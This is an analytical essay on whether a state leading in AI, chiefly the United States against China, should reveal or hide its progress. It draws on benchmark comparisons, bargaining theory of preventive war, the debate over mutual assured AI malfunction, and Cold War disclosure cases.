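# Whether a state that leads in AI should reveal or conceal its progress

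## What a lead in AI is and which facts about it can be shown or hidden

A state that leads its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide how much they should know about its lead. It can show its progress to discourage rivals from challenging it or to persuade them that it means no harm. It can also hide its progress so that rivals do not attack the project or speed up their own. Governments have long faced the same choice over weapons, showing some and hiding others. In AI, it is now mainly the United States that faces this choice, because its companies build the most capable models, and its most important rival is China.

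In November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI systems and people's control over them. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*, the sources said that both companies, two of the leading American developers, have much more advanced systems than the ones they offer the public. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* gives examples from mathematics: an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of problems.

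Suppose that officials in Washington learn of such a model before journalists or Beijing do. This could happen because the US administration has ordered a voluntary framework for early access to new models, which America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* says will improve the government's knowledge of what companies have built. The officials could then announce the model, let Chinese scientists test it, brief allies, classify it, or say nothing and wait. Each choice would give Chinese leaders a different idea of how far behind they are and what Washington may do next. In the real case, Chinese officials could read about the models in the press on the same morning as everyone else, so part of the decision was already made.

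### How large the lead is

An AI lead is the margin, in capability or in months, by which one state's best AI systems exceed a rival's. To express it in months, an evaluator finds the leader's model that equals the rival's best model in ability and counts the time between their release dates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, did this for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches the model overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber capability, meaning skill at breaking into computer systems, it matches the model with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026, a lag of about four months. These lags measure how long ago the leader reached the rival's current capability, and the rival may need more or less time than that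 to reach the leader's.

The newest figures date from late November 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a September estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Open-weight models are those whose parameters are published so that anyone can run them, and most leading Chinese developers release theirs this way. The gap may since have grown to nine months, but that number is a projection of what tighter American controls could do, not a measurement. The article also cites a figure from the research group Epoch AI, which puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A fair summary for late 2026 is about half a year, with three and nine months as the outer bounds.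 This is typical of recent years. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four or more than fourteen.

The lead looks almost negligible on some other measures. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on LiveBench, a public test, and found 81.1 for the best Chinese model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described the new figure as the lowest on record. But on the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, the best Chinese model scored 47 in late November and the best American one 65.

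Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On a test where every strong model scores near the top, a large difference in ability shows up as only a point or two. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 92.9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 41.7 and 80.1.

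The size of the lead also varies by field, and an estimate for one field is easily mistaken for an estimate of the overall lead. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* uses figures from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which in July 2026 put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The UK AISI report makes clear that these figures are for cyber tasks. That same month, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a wide gap. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to attack a browser component, it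 never gained full control, which the strongest models did about 20 times. General rankings also change quickly. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

All these comparisons rest on models that outsiders can test, and the two countries' best systems may not be among them. The public gap is smaller than the real one partly because American companies keep stronger models inside and sell weakened versions of some others. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, is its Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in cyber, biology and AI research. CAISI had to test American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so a Chinese analyst with an ordinary account would see less. Developers also train towards the public tests. According to Interconnects'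 *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. This raises a follower's scores most, though it raises American scores too. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, presented its V4 Pro model as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI, whose tests included two that developers could not have trained on, put it about eight months behind.

The public gap may also be larger than the real one. Chinese companies may be holding back strong models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thinks it quite possible that they "have things privately that are really, really good" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) calls China's true progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. CAISI also belongs to the US government, one of the competitors. The Decoder's *China is falling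 behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda and points out that the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap where CAISI saw a widening one. In June the same index placed GLM-5.2 beside GPT-5.5, while CAISI matched it with the much older GPT-5.2.

Governments therefore disagree about the lead even when they hide nothing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. They warn that in the worst case, two sides go to war, each believing it has a good chance of winning. Showing or hiding a lead changes beliefs that were already uncertain.

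### Five kinds of fact

A state can practice selective disclosure by showing some facts about its lead and hiding others. Five kinds of facts matter, and different people want to know each kind.

A rival's intelligence service first wants to know whether a project exists. Once it knows, it can direct its spies and urge its own leaders to start or enlarge a programme. The existence of AI projects in general is rarely secret, because companies advertise that they are training new models. But a rival may not know that a particular model exists, or that a government has decided to get involved in it.

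Military planners and the people who defend computer networks care about how capable the systems are. If they learn that a model can carry an attack through a company network on its own, they can fix their systems before anyone uses the model against them. They can also judge whether the lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for one state to get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. A state that wants to impress a rival would therefore reveal how capable its systems are, though this is also the fact most likely to frighten the rival.

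Rival laboratories care most about how developers built a system, because knowing the method lets them catch up without repeating the research. They can recover part of the method from the finished model by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs to copy some of its ability. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of deliberately and aggressively distilling American models. American companies have responded by hiding the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the loss, according to Tom's Hardware. A state that shows its capability by letting people use a model therefore also reveals some of the method.

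A rival that knows which data centres train the leading models can plan sabotage, meaning covert or open damage to the project short of general war. Some strategists expect rivals to respond this way to any bid for dominance, and call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Knowing where the chips are can also help a state restrict who uses them. Data centres elsewhere in Asia had been renting computing power to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its planned releases after the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals.

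A rival's political leaders most need to know what the leading state intends to do with its AI systems, and this is also the hardest fact for them to check. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the same data centre can run drug research or cyberattacks. If they knew the leading state's intentions, they could choose between matching it, bargaining with it and attacking it. Public statements are weak evidence of those intentions. Rendall and colleagues recall that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They also recall that President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An official in Beijing could read either statement as a plan or as rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does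 not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, but American policy that relied on this judgement would suffer if it were wrong.

### Concealment, lying, silence and withholding

A state can hide its progress in AI in several ways, with different consequences if its rival finds out. Concealment means taking steps to keep a fact from someone. For example, officials might classify an unreleased model, bind its developers to secrecy and disguise the purchase of its chips. If they also assure Beijing that American companies have nothing beyond their public products, they are lying. A government caught concealing something may look prudent or sinister, depending on what it hid. If it is caught lying, its rival will also be less likely to trust its later assurances, including true ones that it badly needs the rival to believe.

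Silence is weaker than lying or active concealment. A silent government makes no statement about a fact and takes no steps to hide it, so a journalist or a talkative employee can reveal it at any moment. Silence can still mislead people who expect announcements, but if a company that has always published its test results stops, a careful rival will wonder why.

Withholding a product restricts its use but does not hide its abilities. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could not provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign persons, and the company shut off access for everyone. The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Beijing could still see that these models existed and that American officials thought them powerful. The restrictions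 may even have drawn attention to the models' strength. They also gave the companies a reason to conceal their best models, since showing them could invite further intervention.

A developer can mislead without reporting any false numbers by choosing tests on which its model does well. DeepSeek could have supported its claim of near parity for V4 Pro in this way. A state could also exaggerate or understate its lead by choosing which test results to publish.

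### Who is to know

Arguments about war and deterrence focus on what to tell the rival government, but three other audiences can also make a case for being told. Allies need to know about dangerous capabilities to protect themselves, and may resent being left out. British and American institutes already test models together, but the June restriction on Mythos 5 covered all foreign persons, including those from allied countries.

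The legislature approves spending and writes the laws that govern AI companies, and it cannot oversee a lead it does not know about. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes how two lawmakers reacted after the November report. Representative Greg Casar called for Americans to hear directly from the employees who had raised the alarm, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. Lawmakers can hear such evidence in closed session, though it might leak.

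The public bears the risks of AI and, as voters, judges the people who manage it. Anything the government tells the public also reaches the rival, but one government can inform another privately and leave both populations ignorant.

### The four arguments

Two common arguments favour showing a rival a lead in AI, and two favour hiding it. The argument from deterrence is that a rival that sees the leader's strength will not dare to challenge it. The argument from reassurance is that a rival has less reason to fear the worst if it can see what the leader is doing and what it is refraining from doing. Some would hide the lead to avoid an attack, reasoning that a rival will not sabotage a project, or launch a preventive attack (force used now to stop another state from becoming much stronger later), over an advantage it does not know about. Others would hide it to avoid speeding up the race.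 They argue that competitors who learn of a breakthrough know it is possible and have a reason to spend more and take less care.

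## Why a lead can provoke sabotage or preventive attack

The case for hiding a lead to avoid an attack assumes that a lead can provoke one, and it is not obvious why it would. A better AI model in California does Beijing no direct harm, and an attack on the project behind it would bring China heavy losses and might fail. Writers on AI usually explain why a government might attack anyway with a theory of war from political science. James Fearon set it out in 1995 in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and Robert Powell developed it in 2006 in *War as a Commitment Problem*.

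### The commitment problem

Fearon began with the fact that both sides lose lives and money in a war. If two governments fight over a province, one of them ends up with it or they split it, and both would have been better off agreeing to that outcome beforehand. A theory of war between sensible governments therefore has to explain why they fail to reach such an agreement.

One of Fearon's explanations for war is that governments know things about their own strength that they have reason to hide or exaggerate, so each may overrate its chances. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if neither government is aggressive or badly informed. A state that is growing stronger can promise to leave its rival alone, but later it will be strong enough to break the promise, and no higher authority exists to enforce it. A rival that foresees this and expects to be much worse off later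 may decide to fight while it still has a fair chance of winning.

Powell showed that the risk of preventive attack depends heavily on how far and how fast power shifts. If the shift is slow, the rising state can keep the peace with a series of small concessions, because in any one year its rival loses less by waiting than by fighting. If the shift is large and fast, the rising state may be unable to offer enough now to make up for what its rival expects to lose.

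In the extreme case, AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, since other countries could no longer put pressure on it. He does consider whether the United States could write into the rules that govern its AI models that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments, and must block any attempt to build a new model without this safeguard. But he thinks Washington may be reluctant to accept such a tight constraint. Beijing would also need some way to check that the rule was in the models Washington actually used.

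### Attacking now or waiting

A small model makes the reasoning easier to follow. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

Let everything that the leader and its rival are contesting be worth 1. If the rival attacks now, it wins everything with probability p and pays a cost c whether it wins or loses, so on average it gets p − c. If it waits, there is a probability q that the leader gains a decisive advantage, which leaves the rival with a small share t. Otherwise the rival keeps its present share, s. Waiting is therefore worth (1 − q)s + qt, and the rival attacks when

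p − c > (1 − q)s + qt, or equivalently when q > (s − p + c) / (s − t).

Suppose a rival has a 40% chance of winning a fight with the leader. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and fighting lowers the payoff by 0.15 either way, so attacking is worth 0.25 on average. Waiting is worth 0.50 if the leader doesn't gain a decisive advantage and 0.05 if it does. The rival therefore does better by attacking once it thinks the leader's chance of gaining that advantage is above about 56%, even though it would probably lose the fight.

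In the model, the two sides also can't simply make a deal, because the rival can't rely on the leader's promises. Suppose that q is 0.80, so that waiting is worth only 0.14 to the rival. The leader could promise to leave it 0.19 after the shift instead of 0.05. If the leader kept that promise, waiting would be worth 0.252 to the rival, slightly more than attacking, and the leader would get about 0.75 on average, against at most 0.60 if the rival attacked. But once the leader has a decisive advantage it can take 0.95, and the rival knows it. Concessions made today don't solve the problem either. Even if the leader handed over its whole present share, so that s was 1, waiting would be worth 0.24 and the rival would still attack. This is Powell's case of a shift too large for present concessions to prevent an attack.

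The threshold moves a good deal when the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | The rival attacks once q exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.56 |
| The cost of attacking falls from 0.15 to 0.05 | 0.33 |
| The cost of attacking rises to 0.25 | 0.78 |
| The cost of attacking rises to 0.35 or more | It never attacks |
| The share left to the rival afterwards rises from 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.83 |
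| The share left to the rival afterwards rises to 0.25 or more | It never attacks |
| The rival's present share falls from 0.50 to 0.35 | 0.33 |

An easy, low-risk attack becomes attractive much earlier than a difficult, risky one, so sabotage is a more likely response to a lead than war. A rival with little to lose is also more dangerous than one that is doing well. For this reason, Delaney suggests that Russia, which has no other way to compete in AI, may be more inclined than China to sabotage American projects.

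The rival's expected share after the shift matters just as much. Delaney points out that a leader able to defeat any rival might still have strong reasons not to. It could lose the gains from trade, divert resources from its own growth, and risk losing some of its cities if the rival kept a few nuclear weapons. A rival that believed this would expect a larger share and have less reason to attack.

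The model assumes the rival must attack now or never, but a real rival can often wait a few months and attack on almost the same terms, which is a strong reason to hold off while it learns more. The model also fits war better than sabotage, because sabotage usually delays a project without ending it, so the rival may have to act again. All five numbers are the rival's own estimates, which the leader can influence by what it shows and hides, even if it doesn't know them.

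### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on the rival's temptation to attack. Under this theory, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power has a reason not to bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival has reason to fear a project to build superintelligence whether or not the leader keeps control of its AI. If the leader keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten every country. In the model, both outcomes leave the rival with a share close to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI.

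They think such a disadvantage could open up quickly through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, the leader would make a decade of progress in a year. It might then build weapons that gave it wide superiority without affecting its rivals' nuclear deterrents, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly disable a country's infrastructure. In the more extreme case, it could neutralize those deterrents by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by stopping incoming missiles.

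People have considered drastic responses to a rival's rise before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so these cases are better evidence that people consider preventive attacks than that they carry them out.

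Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that AI projects are easy to disrupt. A leader can't currently defend large data centres above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still disrupt the projects. A leader must therefore expect sabotage if even one capable rival finds the project intolerable.

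The rival can choose from responses of increasing severity. The mildest is to spy on the project. Next is covert sabotage that slows the project or spoils its results, then open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that serve them, then physical strikes on the same targets. The most severe is wider hostilities, which could include threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary because the milder responses should be enough.

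They believe this situation already exists, but that states must work to keep it stable. Each side should explain which actions would lead it to respond and how, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. Governments should improve their ability to stop a project by cyberattack, so that they don't need to use missiles. They should build large data centres far from cities, much as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, and stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to extremists or rogue states, who might not respond rationally to threats. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, following the model of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in order to stay vulnerable to each other.

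Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency about data centres too. A rival that can't tell data centres training dangerous new models from those running consumer chatbots may attack both. They propose inspections in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Eventually an AI system might examine code on site and report only whether the project had kept to its declared limits, without giving away commercial or military secrets. They also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states halt a project together.

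Under this scheme, the leader would have to show its rival a good deal and deliberately leave itself open to attack. Among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM, Delaney lists not pursuing the very highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into a project and disable it without missiles. In the model, MAIM makes an attack easier, which lowers the value of q at which the rival attacks. A leader that understands this should slow down to keep q below the threshold. If it refuses to slow down, the same measures only make it more vulnerable.

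### The objections to MAIM

Delaney separates the forecast that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that governments should want it, and he splits the forecast into three claims. He thinks it about 70% likely that China will expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to end its status as a great power or bring down its ruling party. If so, he puts the chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months at about 60%. If that happens too, he thinks the United States is about 60% likely to back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole forecast.

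These figures are one analyst's judgements. The first two multiply to 42%, and the United States does not back down in two-fifths of those cases, which implies a chance of about 17% that China sabotages American projects and the United States continues anyway. Delaney notes that the United States might not race at all if it expected China to act and expected to back down in response, so the real figure could be lower.

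One objection is that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear attack is a single event, whereas AI improves in many small steps, and the leader can enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually so that its rival never has an obvious moment to act. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats this criticism from an earlier essay that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They doubt that a government could ever be sure enough of its rival's progress to justify starting a war. (Whether rivals can observe progress at all is a separate dispute.)

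*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, names fully autonomous AI research as a red line but argues that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. If talks fail to make the limits clear, a mild act of sabotage can show the leading state that it has gone too far.

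This answers part of the objection. Vague threats can deter, and Delaney cites the similar case of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. But everyone notices when a country loses its electricity, while research inside a company may go from mostly to fully automated without anyone agreeing on the date. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that transparency would let states agree on earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety. Rivals would still have difficulty telling when slow progress had crossed the line, or acting in time if progress were very fast.

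The RAND researchers are more worried about escalation. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat of a full attack isn't credible. If governments adopted the doctrine anyway, each would grow more suspicious of the other, and a misreading could start a war. They call this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Delaney adds that a country may see a limited attack on its AI infrastructure as something larger, because that infrastructure is so closely tied to its economy and armed forces.

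Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states towards rash attacks anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder gives them smaller steps to take first. They are right that the temptation to attack doesn't depend on the doctrine, since the rival in the model attacks without one. But a doctrine can still make things worse. Delaney observes that physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside present norms, which helps hold governments back. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become more accepting of sabotage, and want them to. If that happened, attacking would be less politically damaging, and states would find it easier to justify attacks based on a mistake.

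The threat may also fail to deter the leader. Rehman and his co-authors point out that a state which stops its programme under threat loses the programme, just as it would if the rival destroyed it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can still steer the leader away from the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and that a leader which insists on racing must spend heavily on protection. This reply is sensible, but the result would be a slower and more cautious race instead of the standoff promised in the original proposal.

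Much of the remaining argument concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, both superpowers could retaliate after a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking first. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic by relying on a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and call the nuclear parallel a teaching device. They say that MAIM means preemption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't matter whether the victim can retaliate or even identify the saboteur. They add that MAIM needs to last only some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

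Given this concession, the long nuclear peace can no longer count as evidence that MAIM would be stable. The comparison with Iran offers limited support because Iran has no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do.

Even if MAIM would work, whether a government should want it depends on how it weighs the dangers of superintelligence against those of nuclear war. Delaney compares three futures: a war between the United States and China that turns nuclear, a negotiated joint slowdown, and an American race with no interference. Someone who thinks that controlling superintelligence is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some sabotage to get one, while someone who expects a nuclear winter to be catastrophic, and thinks that MAIM makes it likely, would want to avoid provoking anyone.

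### How likely a preventive attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that push states towards preventive war and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI). RAND later published a fuller study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and his colleagues rate the likelihood of a preventive attack as low, but Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to act against any threatening project.

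Some of this gap exists because the two sides count different actions. Burdette and his colleagues consider military action, while MAIM and Delaney's 60% also include cyberattacks and covert sabotage. One can consistently think that China would probably interfere with a threatening American project but almost certainly would not bomb it.

Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would let a state conquer its rivals, which is the fear that makes preventive war tempting. Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI will not undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that a state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny beside those of its adversaries, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to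 invade. Fearon argues that even enormous economic growth from AI would not give the leader a safe way to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

To escape this, Fearon says, the leader would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work together in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The rival could make this harder by using decoys or by choosing its movements with something like a coin toss, which no intelligence could predict without information it lacks. A perfect missile defence would face similar difficulties, and the rival could also deliver its weapons by other means, such as smuggling. Fearon still sees dangers in AGI. He expects states that doubt their deterrents to build more weapons, which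 has its own dangers, and he worries more about terrorists using AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

In the model, Fearon's argument implies two reasons for a rival not to attack. A rival that keeps a working nuclear deterrent will still have a substantial share after the leader pulls ahead, and the leader's nuclear weapons would inflict heavy losses on any attacker. A rival that expects to keep a share of at least 0.25 never attacks. The argument applies less to covert sabotage, which involves small losses and is unlikely to bring a nuclear response.

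Rendall and colleagues agree that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since it is still only theoretical. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. They also question Fearon's confidence about the limits of superintelligence. He is sceptical of a threat that no one can define, but they reply that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

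Mazarr sees less danger of a sudden crisis. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, earlier in some fields than others, with years between a scientific idea and a usable weapon. He reads most reports as suggesting that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, and that they care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. If power shifts this gradually, Powell's theory implies that the two sides have a better chance of managing the change through bargaining.

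A deliberate war over AI seems unlikely under present conditions. The countries with the strongest programmes have nuclear weapons, their leaders don't appear to expect a decisive advantage soon, and an attacker would have to hit many targets. Attacks on AI facilities would be more likely during a war that began for another reason. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Sabotage could happen without any of these conditions if a rival were worried enough and thought it could get away with it.

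All these judgements depend on what leaders believe, and their beliefs may be wrong. Mueller, who also has a chapter in the RAND collection, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike was technically impossible. Discussing RAND's work on preventive attack in *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) similarly concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a difficult choice for anyone who advises governments, because officials who understand what AI might do can prepare for it but may also see a reason to attack. A leading state faces a version of this choice when it decides how much to tell its rival.

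Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three groups. A state can make an attack less likely to succeed, for instance by strengthening or hiding its facilities. It can threaten to retaliate, although it can't easily punish a cyberattack or sabotage if it doesn't know who was responsible. Or it can make peace more attractive to its rival through transparency or shared technology. Some of these measures conflict. If the United States hid its main data centres, China would find them harder to hit but would also have no way to confirm that the work inside was harmless.

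## Showing a lead to deter a rival

A threat to retaliate deters only a rival that knows about it and believes it. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, quotes President Reagan's science adviser on secret weapons: "There's no deterrence in a black program." In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but an attack comes anyway because Moscow has told nobody about it. Mahnken notes that the real Soviet Union built a version of this machine, called Perimetr, and also kept it secret for some time.

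A state might show its lead in AI to deter ordinary aggression, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan or a cyberattack on American banks, or to deter an attack on the AI project itself. To deter ordinary aggression, it has to show that AI has already strengthened its forces or its defences. To deter an attack on the project, it has to show that the attack would fail or do the attacker more harm than good. Showing how good its models are does neither, and may give the rival a better reason to destroy them.

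In both cases the argument assumes that the rival notices the display, believes it, has no quick way to cancel the advantage, and concludes that attacking is the worse choice. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls Henry Kissinger's formula that deterrence is capability multiplied by will and by the opponent's belief in both. If the opponent does not believe at all, deterrence is zero, however strong the deterring state is.

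### Capabilities that stop working once a rival knows

A tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but some other capabilities may not, because they depend on a weakness that the enemy can repair. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, call these clandestine capabilities. The clearest example is a software flaw that lets an intruder into a network, which is useful only until the owner installs an update.

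If a state hides a capability that exploits a weakness in its rival, the rival will underrate the state's strength and may start a war that it wrongly expects to win. If the state proves that it has the capability, the rival can repair the weakness, and the state loses both the weapon and its deterrent effect. The state can also announce the capability without proof, but the rival may think it is bluffing.

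Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal clandestine military capabilities. Green and Long think this is too simple, because revealing a capability can deter a rival, reassure allies and influence which forces the rival builds. Timing matters a great deal. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, a display might persuade the rival to back down, but the rival can then repair its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. Long argues in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast interview, that states benefit most from revealing capabilities during a long peacetime rivalry, when they can lock in the political gains.

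Green and Long find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it has other ways of doing the same job and when its rival would be slow to find a countermeasure. A state should therefore keep a capability secret if it has no substitute and the rival could easily counter it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), they give the example of CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting the Soviet command system, including its control of nuclear forces. Washington did not hint at it, apparently because Moscow could have fixed the weakness fairly easily.

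The opposite case arose in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about what had happened. The release revealed that the Americans could hear Soviet air defence forces. But the United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

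Green and Long's main case is the American effort to find Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was good at this and kept its success secret, because it believed that tracking the submarines gave it a warning of major war that few other sources could provide. It also feared that the Soviets could respond quickly, for instance by making the submarines quieter. Then John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret to Moscow. The Soviets built missiles with a much longer range and kept the submarines closer to home, where other forces could protect them. The Americans needed years to recover part of their ability to track them.

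By the 1980s, American admirals were speaking openly about hunting Soviet submarines, including in testimony to Congress, because they had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet ones whatever they learned. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show Soviet leaders "the mountain" of American military industry and convince them that it was too high to climb.

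Long judges that these disclosures were fairly effective, but other evidence makes this less certain. Since the early 1970s Soviet writers had stressed how well submarines could hide. McConnell, in *A Possible Change in Soviet Views on the Prospects for Anti-Submarine Warfare*, saw an apparent shift in this view in the summer of 1982, with a first sign in 1979–80. Moscow seems to have noticed a change, but it may have started to revise its view before the admirals said much in public, and Walker's ring was still supplying it with secrets. The admirals may also have been too confident, since Cote, in a history of the contest, dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s.

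Holmes, who teaches strategy at the US Naval War College, accepts Green and Long's main argument but has several doubts about how they make it. He objects that they use "capability" to mean a piece of equipment, when it properly means the ability to do something. A navy can let its rival know that it can hit ships from several hundred miles away without revealing how the missile finds them. Green and Long had made a similar suggestion in 2017. They believe the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how they worked. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

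Holmes adds that secrecy harms military performance, because crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions will use it badly. He also warns that observers often judge strength by appearance. Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennae on deck and looked invincible, while the better American ships kept their missiles inside the hull and looked dull. A leader in AI could also look weaker than it is if its most important advantage did not show up in public test scores. Holmes thinks Green and Long say too little about what their Cold War findings mean for today's submarine rivalries.

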